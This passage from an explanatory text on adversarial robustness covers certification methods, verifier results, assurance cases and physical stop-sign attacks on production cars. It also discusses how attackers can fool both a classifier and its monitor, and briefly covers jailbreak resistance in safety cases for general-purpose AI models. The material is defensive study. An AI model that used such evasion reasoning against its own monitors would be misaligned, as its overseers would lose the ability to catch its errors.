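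Developers can also train a network to keep its bounds tight, which makes it easier to certify but usually less accurate.

### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a different classifier from the one they start with. *Randomized smoothing* adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input x, runs an ordinary classifier f on each copy and returns the most common label. The result is a new classifier, g. If f gives the most common label with probability p<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up with probability p<sub>B</sub>, then g cannot change its answer within a Euclidean distance of

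r = (σ/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>))

With σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, the two values of Φ<sup>−1</sup> are about 2.33 and −2.33, so r = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof is short when there are only two labels. Suppose an attacker moves x by δ. Of all the classifiers that give label A to a share p<sub>A</sub> of the noisy copies, the one whose share falls the most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, its share is Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>), so g still outputs A. The bound σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) is also the distance to the nearest error in Ford and colleagues' formula for noise. They had to measure whether real boundaries are roughly flat, but this proof holds for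 any shape of f's boundary because a flat one is the worst case.

The guarantee applies only to g. The original classifier f may still misclassify an input very close to x, so a developer who deploys f without the vote has no certificate.

Nobody can compute p<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. If 30,000 noisy copies all get label A, then by the calculation used earlier for statistical testing, p<sub>A</sub> is above 0.9999 with 95 percent confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.86. The calculation is valid here because the defender draws the noise, although it was not valid for attacks. The theorem then turns a result about average noise into one about every change up to the certified radius. The certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, which the defender can reduce by taking more samples.

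The computation needed grows quickly with the radius. Doubling the radius from 1.86 with the same σ would take about 60 trillion noisy copies, and the network would have to give them all the same label. Raising σ takes less computation, but the added noise hides more of the picture.

A radius of 1.16 is also smaller than it may sound. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, alters each number by less than one brightness step out of 255. The radius also allows a large change to a single pixel, but it doesn't allow a patch of 100 pixels to turn from black to white, which is a change of about 17 because each pixel has three colour numbers.

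Some networks can be certified without a vote or a separate verifier. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain how to build a network with a known *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. For Euclidean distance, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, it is about 0.49. Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the easy way to estimate it is to multiply the constants of the layers, which usually gives a number so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore restrict each layer to a constant of 1.

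### Certified accuracy in 2019 and now

The ImageNet results in the table come from Cohen and colleagues, whose certified method was the only one at the time that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. The last three rows are for more recent networks, with proofs from bound propagation with splitting, as reported by Ladner and colleagues. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

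| Pictures | Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | L<sub>2</sub>, 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | L<sub>2</sub>, 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | L<sub>2</sub>, 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| ImageNet | L<sub>2</sub>, 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | L<sub>∞</sub>, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L<sub>∞</sub>, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | L<sub>∞</sub>, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

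Smoothing has improved since 2019, mainly because researchers now put a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of the classifier, so that an ordinary pretrained classifier can handle the noisy copies. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser's mistakes produce images unlike the classifier's training data. They trained the classifier on the worst of these mistakes and report the highest certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion methods still rank first on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long to run as its own method.

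*LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz networks to a billion parameters and reports the best results in nearly every comparison. The exception is CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 108/255 (about 0.42), where a network from 2022 still leads with a certified accuracy of 49.0 percent.

For pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the 35.5 percent certified accuracy in the table is far below the 73.71 percent accuracy of the leading uncertified network under attack. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34 percent of the test pictures, so the certified network's true robust accuracy can't be above about 36.8 percent. The certified network also gets fewer clean pictures right than the uncertified network does under attack. The uncertified network is probably much more robust, but nobody has been able to prove it.

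For changes of up to 2/255, running time matters more. One network has a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent, and the verifier timed out on 6.6 percent of the pictures. A wider version has a certified accuracy of 60.3 percent, with timeouts on 14.3 percent. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be from 60.3 to 74.6 percent, so it may be the more robust of the two.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

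Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. The 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters. The table shows results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
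| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network, though some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel. It proved none for the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth of the size, and found counterexamples to four-fifths of their properties. Two of the three sign networks have a test accuracy above 95 percent on German signs. The result may not hold for other sign classifiers, because the properties covered only nine photographs and the networks use weights limited to +1 and −1 to save computing power. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet properties are harder than average because the organisers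 of those tests had removed pictures that a basic method could certify.

### From "certified" to "secure"

People who hear that a model is certifiably robust may conclude that attackers cannot fool it. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The model's label does not change within a distance r of the input it received.
2. The label is right.
3. Nobody has altered the input already.
4. The attacker cannot make changes larger than r, or of a different kind.
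5. The attacker therefore cannot make the model err.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest "class changing example", which need not be an adversarial example.

A proof of robustness also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result, which could be an invalid counterexample or a false proof. The winner had one and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, which its developers wrote over two months using mostly the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, had none. The organisers usually don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, they accept a claimed counterexample only if the tool can produce a valid one, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

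Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks round at every step. An input very close to a decision boundary can therefore get different labels from different software.

A certificate can be valid even when the label is wrong. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with a fixed probability of 0.75. Under the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.25, every input gets a certified radius of 0.34. If there are ten equally common classes, nine out of ten of these certificates are for a wrong label. Certified accuracy on a labelled test set would reveal the problem, because it counts only correct labels and would be 10 percent. The example is therefore a warning about certificates issued in use, when nobody has the true label to compare.

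**A certificate does not show that the input is untouched**, because an attacker's altered picture can have one too. Suppose a picture of a stop sign lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary with "Speed Limit 45", and an attacker moves it 2.5 straight across that boundary. The altered picture is 1.5 inside the wrong region, so its certificate can have a larger radius than the original's. Someone who sees only the altered picture and its radius cannot tell that it was altered. Cullen and colleagues suggest that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near boundaries, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

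This objection doesn't apply to an attacker who must stay within the certified radius. If the received picture has a certified radius of 1.5 and the attacker could have moved it by at most 1, the original must lie inside the certified region, so the model gives both pictures the same label. That label is wrong only if the model also misclassifies the original. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant under such limits.

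A certificate applies only if the attacker stays within the certified set, and this premise is the hardest to defend. A certificate for one distance measure covers only some of the changes allowed under another. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 covers changes to every pixel of up to about 5/255, but not the 8/255 that most tests on that dataset allow. Rotations and shifts are usually outside the certified set, and so are most stickers.

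Certificates for text have the same problem. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerned small classifiers that recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human or asks for medical advice. Another model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points and asked whether the classifier labelled every point in the box correctly. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a new rewording could fall outside a certified box, and a counterexample might be a point that no real sentence produces.

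Cullen and colleagues also claim that certificates can help attackers, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. A published radius marks out a region with no errors, so an attacker can skip that region and search farther away. But secrecy offers little protection against a white-box attacker, who can compute the radius independently. Knowing the radius also doesn't create any errors inside it.

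### What defenders of certificates say

Brau and colleagues, who favour certified networks, agree that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label while the model is in use, and they say that no current approach comes close to this. They also treat robustness and certifiability as independent. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, while a simple linear classifier is easy to certify but its predictions may be stable only under tiny changes to the input.

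Advocates of certificates argue that a correct certificate provides a guarantee even about changes nobody has tried, which testing cannot do. If a network's certified accuracy on a set of test pictures is 35.5 percent, no attack within the limits the certificate covers can push its accuracy on those pictures below that figure. As an estimate for new pictures, the figure has the usual margin of sampling error and depends on those pictures resembling the test set.

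A certificate can also be useful for a single input. Cullen and colleagues think a missing certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on. An operator could send inputs that lack one to a person. Lipschitz networks suit this screening because they produce the radius in the same pass as the label. Smoothing takes thousands of passes per picture, although these can run in parallel.

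Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and that certificates are still a research tool for specialists who understand their limits. They agree that partial protection helps, but worry that talk of guarantees will lead companies to neglect other precautions, which they call "security theater". They support this concern mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which they say companies can turn into advertising. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how people will interpret it. A claim such as "35.5 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to 8/255" is hard to mistake for general protection, but "certifiably robust" omits both the percentage and the permitted change.

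## Arguing from a model's robustness to a system's safety

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack describe a classifier inside a car, but anyone who decides whether the car may drive on public roads needs to know whether the whole car is safe. To argue from the classifier's robustness to the car's safety, an engineer needs further premises about the camera, the brakes, the driver, the roads and anyone who might tamper with the signs. An *assurance case* sets out such premises in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

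### What an assurance case contains

Engineers usually call the document a safety case or a security case, depending on its subject. British regulation requires safety cases for nuclear energy. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes their use for cars and medical devices and growing interest in using them for security.

The main parts are:

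- A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this car stops at stop signs in daylight".
- *Evidence* is material that bears directly on a claim, such as test results, a proof or accident records.
- An *argument* explains why some evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim.
- An *assumption* is something the argument takes for granted, such as that nobody will use the system at night.

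A safety case also needs a scope, because a car that is safe in one town may not be safe in another. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer has to explain why the results show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and listing the good practices it followed is not enough.

A reviewer can doubt a case at any of these points. The test software may have had a bug, the tests may be sound but have little bearing on the claim, or an assumption may be false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. "The car passed 30,000 tests, so it will rarely fail" is not deductive. It becomes deductive, at a stated level of confidence, only if the engineer adds the premise that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the tests, which is false when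 an attacker chooses the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that deductive steps can require more evidence, but stating the premise lets a reviewer question it.

Critics object that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance, because they are hard to write adequately and hard to review well. The developer who writes the case also usually wants the system approved.

### The six stages of AMLAS

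The best-known method for writing a safety case for a machine-learning component is set out in the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a ready-made pattern of claims with their own evidence, and they may have to return to an earlier stage if the results are bad.

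1. Scoping. Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole system and decide which of them the component has to meet. For example, it might have to find pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. The requirement can be looser if another component or a person can catch its mistakes.
2. Safety requirements. They turn this into targets that someone can measure on the model. The targets must cover both performance and robustness, and should reflect the harm that each error could do. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.
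3. Data. Developers specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They set some aside for verification, which the people building the model must not see.
4. Learning. They train the model, record the reasons for their choices and run internal tests.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers test the model on the data set aside, prove properties of it mathematically, or do both.
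6. Deployment. Engineers install the model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, and monitor its inputs, outputs and assumptions in use.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole process to a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, which shows how much documentation it takes to get from a model's test score to a safety claim, even for one component.

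AMLAS introduces robustness at its second stage, with a narrower meaning than in the 2004 taxonomy. Hawkins and colleagues define it as performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, giving flooded roads and failing sensors as examples. AMLAS includes security requirements only if they affect the safety of the model's output. A requirement to withstand stickers that hide a stop sign would clearly qualify, so AMLAS can cover adversarial robustness, but engineers have to identify the requirement themselves. At the last stage, the guidance mentions "adversarial behaviours" as a possible source of bad inputs but gives no method for testing them.

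Hawkins and colleagues also doubt the value of many robustness proofs. A proof that one picture keeps its label when pixel values change by less than 0.06 gives a user little idea of how the network will behave in rain. They want engineers to translate such results into terms that matter to the system, such as steering angles. The aircraft proofs by Katz and colleagues already do this because their inputs are distances, speeds and courses.

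### The case for an underwater vehicle

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) contains a more numerical safety case for an unmanned underwater vehicle. In the simulation, the vehicle follows a route through a tank, inspects objects such as a pipe and a gas canister, and returns to a docking cage. It identifies the objects with a neural network.

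They started from what the people involved would want, such as no collisions and a safe distance from every object. They then looked for hazards by asking what would happen if each flow of data in the vehicle were late, missing or wrong. If the network gave the path planner the wrong object, for instance, the vehicle could navigate erratically, come too close to an oil pipeline or hit it. The precautions they proposed included acoustic guidance and keeping a larger distance when the network is uncertain.

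The next step was a *fault tree*, a diagram that works back from an accident to the component failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, the engineer adds their probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small. If an accident needs two failures together, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. The engineer then works down the tree from an acceptable accident rate to find the highest error rate each component may have.

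The network's misclassification probability, at the bottom of the tree, comes from robustness evidence. Dong and colleagues estimated it from the network's errors on slightly altered pictures, using the cell method described earlier. They propose setting the acceptable accident rate, at the top, by comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but note that there may be little data on how often people make such mistakes.

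The safety case has acknowledged gaps. Its argument covers only classifying objects, not locating them, detecting them in time or tracking them. The diagram has a box for security, but it is empty. That may be reasonable for a vehicle that most people can't get near, but a carmaker who reused the template as it stands would leave attacks with adversarial stickers unaddressed.

Their experiments also show that making a network more robust can both strengthen and weaken a safety case. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the estimated misclassification probability from 31.5 to 9.7 percent but raised ordinary test error from 8.5 to 16.3 percent. An engineer who put the first pair of figures into a fault tree would conclude that the training had made the system much safer, but the second pair would lead to the opposite conclusion. The estimated misclassification probability depends on how much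 noise the engineer expects in use, so the engineer needs to justify using one pair rather than the other.

For the vehicles, Dong and colleagues report average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Adversarial training lowered the underwater network's mean score from 0.92 to 0.85, and its score for the docking cage from 0.91 to 0.71. It lowered the mean score from 0.99 to 0.80 on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. The score for crossing signs hardly changed, but the score for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that such training can harm reliability if it lowers accuracy too much.

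### A stop-sign argument, and an attack on it

Suppose a carmaker wants to claim that, in daylight and on approved roads, a car with driver assistance will fail to stop at a stop sign at most once in 10 million approaches. It argues that the car fails to stop only if both the sign-recognition component and the driver miss the sign. The component misses it at most once in 10,000 approaches, and the driver at most once in 1,000. If these misses are independent, both occur together at most once in 10 million approaches.

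The table shows what supports each part of the argument in ordinary use and how an attacker can undermine it.

| Part of the argument | Evidence from ordinary use | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The component misses at most 1 sign in 10,000 | No misses in 30,000 approaches drawn at random from recorded drives | Alter a sign so that the component misses it nearly every time |
| Future approaches will resemble the recorded ones | New drives show the same mix of roads, signs and weather | Add a kind of sign that was not on the recordings |
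| The component works in rain, glare and dirt | Tests with graded amounts of each | Use a pattern that these tests do not include |
| Small pixel changes do not alter the label | Certificates for a share of the test pictures | Make a change larger than the certified one |
| The driver misses at most 1 sign in 1,000 | Studies of drivers using the system | Choose a sign that is partly hidden by a tree |
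| The two misses are independent | Few recorded cases in which both missed a sign | Alter signs where drivers are already likely to fail |

The first row is the main support for the claim, and 30,000 tests without a miss give 95 percent confidence in it. An attack on a sign can succeed even if all of this evidence is correct, because the evidence is a sound sample only of approaches to unaltered signs.

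If stickers make the component miss one particular sign 90 percent of the time, and the driver still misses it only once in 1,000 approaches, the car will fail to stop there on about 9 approaches in 10,000, which is 9,000 times the claimed rate. Averaged over all roads, the failure rate doubles if about one approach in 9,000 is to an altered sign. These rates will be higher if the driver has stopped watching for signs because the car usually catches them.

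Robustness evidence could help with the first and fourth rows. A test with stickers would directly address the attack in the first row, though it would show only the best attack the testers found. A certificate would support the fourth row, and it would also strengthen the first if it covered changes as large as those that occur in real camera images. Neither can help with the last two rows, which are about people.

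### Attacks on production cars

We have assumed so far that an attack on the classifier is also an attack on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues investigated how general such results are in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at NDSS 2025).

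The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs, and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use a pattern to hide a sign from a detector, and computed each pattern with two publicly available detectors. They had no access to the cars' software, so they relied on the patterns transferring to it.

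On sunny afternoons, they put up the printed signs on the empty roof of a parking structure and drove towards them at 5 miles an hour from about 50 metres away. Five pairings of car and sign, three attacks and two source detectors made 30 combinations, and they drove each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed every unaltered sign.

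Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two worked every time, which makes the overall success rate 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transferred attacks in the original papers. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. One used the detector attack that Eykholt's group published in 2018, which had transferred to other research models 18.9 percent of the time. That car was more vulnerable to this pattern than the research models were, and the other cars were less vulnerable than those models.

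With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the results, because each drive gives the detector many chances to see the sign. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed. A larger gap is that the test used old attacks that came from other models. Someone who owned one of these cars could keep adjusting the pattern until it worked, so their success rate could exceed 6.67 percent. The test also covered only attacks that hide a sign, and it recorded what the car displayed, not whether it braked.

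### Memory that helps against one attack and not another

Wang and colleagues think part of the difference comes from how cars use a detector's output. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds once it is out of view, but these cars seem to store a sign until they have passed it.

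To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed during every part of the approach, since one correct detection is enough. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach has m parts and the attack succeeds with probability p in each, independently. Then

hiding succeeds with probability p<sup>m</sup>

a fake sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>

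With p = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding works about 3 percent of the time and a fake sign about 97 percent. A model's score under attack would be 50 percent in both cases.

Wang and colleagues used these formulas to rescore the published hiding attacks, this time on research detectors to which the attacker had full access. The attacks' average success rates were 57, 87 and 48 percent per video frame, but fell to 7, 45 and 5 percent with memory. The second attack, from 2019, also had a version that creates a fake sign. Per frame, this version seemed about a third as effective as hiding, but with memory it succeeded 88 percent of the time.

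The formulas probably overstate the protection against hiding attacks, because an attack that succeeds in one part of a car's approach is more likely to succeed in the next. A pattern that works well in the afternoon light, for example, tends to work all the way to the junction. Memory also doesn't explain which cars resisted, since the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car the researchers fooled had it. These results are a good reason to test whole cars, but why these cars did well is still unknown.

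A system can also be less safe than its model's robustness score suggests because of parts that contain no machine learning. Safety guidance from the University of York describes a vehicle whose planner sets the target speed. Even if the vehicle's detector were perfectly robust, someone who fed false data to the planner could drive the vehicle into an obstacle that its sensors had correctly detected, or set off the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

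### Why a second model helps less than it seems

The usual remedy for an unreliable component is a second one. If two sign classifiers each get 1 percent of inputs wrong, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same input only once in 10,000 times:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose an attack fools the first classifier 90 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the inputs that fool the first also fool the second. Both are then wrong in

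0.90 × 0.60 = 54%

of attempts. The second classifier has cut the attacker's success rate from 90 to 54 percent, a little less than half, where it had cut the rate of random errors by a factor of 100. Independence was an assumption about ordinary inputs, and adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

Even without an attacker, the assumption usually leads to an underestimate of how often both classifiers fail together. Suppose that 5 percent of signs are hard to read, that each classifier misreads a fifth of these, and that neither ever misreads an easy one. Each has an error rate of 1 percent, as before. If their errors on the hard signs are independent, both fail on 4 percent of those signs. That is one in 500 of all signs, or 20 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two error rates. An attacker can make joint failure even more likely by deliberately making a sign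 that is hard for both.

Combining frames from one camera has the same weakness. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that cannot meet its accuracy requirement on every frame, so the system takes a majority vote over several. If a detector is right on 80 percent of frames and its errors are independent, a vote over five frames is right 94 percent of the time. Eykholt's stickers changed the label on 84.8 percent of frames filmed from a moving car. If those errors were also independent, a five-frame vote would raise that to 97 percent, because voting makes the more likely outcome on a single frame even more likely.

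A second source of information that the same sticker cannot affect, such as a digital map of stop signs, would help more. The map can be out of date, but an attacker would need a separate attack on it or on the car's estimate of its position. Wang and colleagues checked 13 brands and, for 12 of them, found no sign in manuals or on websites that the brand combines the camera with any such source. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives guidance on using diversity and several layers of defence in autonomous vehicles. A case that relies on diversity still needs evidence of how often one attack defeats both parts. Engineers can measure this better by attacking the two together than by attacking each alone.

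### Monitors, rejection and human review

A system can also check for inputs that its model shouldn't handle. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing inputs statistically with the training data, using the model's confidence, and checking that conditions such as daylight still hold. If a check fails, the car can hand control to the driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a separate template for systems built around a monitor, because the monitor's reliability needs its own argument.

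Such checks work best on accidental problems such as darkness, because an attacker can search for an input that fools both the classifier and the monitor. Tramèr and colleagues did this to the defence that had a detector for each class. Confidence is also a weak signal, because attacks can produce wrong answers with very high confidence. A missing certificate is a better reason to reject an input, but many ordinary inputs also lack one.

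False alarms limit how much a human reviewer can help. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor flags 95 percent of attacks and 1 percent of ordinary inputs. Then about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. If attackers learn to avoid the monitor and it catches only 20 percent of attacks, about 50 of every 51 alarms are false. A reviewer who has seen 50 harmless inputs in a row may approve the next one without much thought.

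Hawkins and colleagues warn about a related problem, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. Human reviewers can also catch errors only in the cases they are sent. If the selection rule sends them only cases where the model is uncertain, like the phishing detector's rule described earlier, they never see the model's confident errors.

Rejecting inputs can be harmful too. A spam filter can hold a suspicious message for an hour with little harm, but a car at 60 miles an hour has to act on every frame. The York guidance treats an emergency function that activates too often as a hazard in itself. An attacker who cannot hide a stop sign might therefore trigger the monitor instead, making cars brake on a busy road.

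These layers can still be worth having. If a monitor catches half of the attacks that get past the classifier, and a driver catches most of the rest, few of those attacks will cause an accident. But the engineer has to measure each layer on the inputs that got past the previous one. Multiplying rates measured separately on ordinary inputs repeats the mistake made with the two classifiers.

### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

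The stop-sign case failed because an attacker could falsify its premises, although the evidence for them was sound. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, had made this point about safety-critical systems in general. They proposed taking an existing safety case and working out what an attack would do to it. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A safety case is meant to show that a system is acceptably safe in the environment where people will use it.
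2. For many systems, that environment includes people who may attack it.
3. An attack can falsify premises that the case depends on, such as the independence of two components.
4. A case that does not consider attacks has therefore not shown that the system is acceptably safe.

Menon and Vidalis illustrate the third premise with an example from ordinary software. Engineers often separate safety-critical code from the rest so that, for example, a fault in the entertainment system can't affect the brakes. An intruder may be able to break that separation, and then every argument that relied on it fails.

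Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues applied the idea to a smart device in a later paper, also called *Security-Informed Safety*. They call a safety demonstration that ignores security "incomplete and unconvincing". The UK government's National Protective Security Authority repeats the judgement almost word for word in its own *Security-informed safety* guidance.

A car can be safe despite a known weakness if nobody has a reason to exploit it, or if a driver reliably catches the errors. Showing this is part of considering attacks. Under the thesis, the engineer has to give those reasons and support them. AMLAS's short reference to adversarial inputs does not do this, and neither does the empty security box in the underwater case.

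*Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, offers a framework for a *co-assurance case*, a combined argument for safety and security that covers a system's whole life. It starts from the premise that regulators already require attention to both, but there is little guidance on how to structure the argument.

Assurance cases have also spread to general-purpose AI models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws on cases for autonomous vehicles and on templates for *inability arguments*, in which a developer argues that a model lacks the skill to do a certain kind of harm. If the model lacks that skill, its resistance to jailbreaks hardly matters for that harm, because a user who gets past its restrictions still can't get useful help. If the model has the skill, the developer has to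 argue that its safeguards will hold, so the case depends on adversarial robustness. Evidence for inability has a familiar weakness, because it consists largely of failed attempts to get the model to perform the task, and someone else may find a prompt that works.

### One case or two?

Some engineers object to combining safety and security in a single case because the evidence for them differs. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) points out that safety cases have a much longer history, and that safety engineers usually have wide access to information, while companies treat threat analyses as secret. For example, a carmaker can publish how often its component misses a snowy sign, but publishing the sticker pattern that best fools the component would help attackers.

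Random tests also differ from failed attacks in giving a confidence level for the component's miss rate. If an engineer combines their results into one probability of failing to stop, a reader can't tell which part came from a sample and which from someone's judgement of attackers.

Evidence about snow and evidence about attacks also go out of date at different speeds. Evidence about snow stays good until the climate, the roads or the car changes, which the owner can usually foresee. Evidence about attacks can become worthless in a day, without any change to the car, if somebody publishes a better attack. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, note that cyber threats change the traditional tempo of safety engineering. A safety case that takes a year to approve could rest on robustness tests that are obsolete by the time it is approved.

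This objection is strong against combining safety and security in a single number, but weaker against combining them in a single argument. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* reviewed published cases of several types and found no noticeable differences between them when engineers used them for security, so the same notation can evidently express both safety and security claims. Keeping two separate documents risks each team assuming that the other has dealt with attacks such as the stickers.

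A workable compromise is to keep the attack claims in their own branch of the case, linked to every safety claim that depends on them. Dong and colleagues already recommend re-estimating the operational profile and other quantities as new data arrive, and Bloomfield and Rushby want assurance to continue in small steps throughout a system's life. For the stop sign, the branch might claim that a named team, with full access to the component and 50 days to test it, found no sticker pattern that hid the sign in more than 5 percent of approaches. It would include the date, a list of the attacks the team tried and an instruction to repeat the tests whenever someone publishes a new attack. If the claim failed, the engineer could follow the links to the claimed miss rate of one in 10,000, withdraw that claim, and have the cars slow down at every junction where the map shows a stop sign until a new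 version was ready.

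## What standards and laws require

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, also covers accidental failures and attacks separately, in consecutive paragraphs of Article 15. That article sets technical requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. The duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

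### The wording of Article 15

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Two later paragraphs expand on this:

- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur within them or in their environment. It mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this.
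- Paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities and so change what the systems do or how well they work. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

The article contains no numbers. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a web page with a non-binding summary, adds only that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. Providers must declare the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 also requires them to declare the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which they tested it. The Act does not specify how high these levels should be.

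### One weakness under two paragraphs

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that paragraph 4 covers failures with unintentional causes and paragraph 5 covers those with intentional causes. In the Act's terminology, adversarial robustness therefore falls under cybersecurity, not robustness.

Suppose police use a camera to compare passers-by with a watch list. One man on the list wears large sunglasses because the day is bright. Another wears frames printed with a pattern computed to defeat face recognition. The network misses both men, perhaps because of the same weakness. The first miss falls under paragraph 4 and the second under paragraph 5, though the recording may not show which is which.

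Which paragraph applies could affect how much the provider has to do. Nolte and colleagues point out that "as resilient as possible" is stricter than "resilient", especially since paragraph 5 also allows solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". They suggest that the law may be stricter about accidents because providers have more control over them than over attacks.

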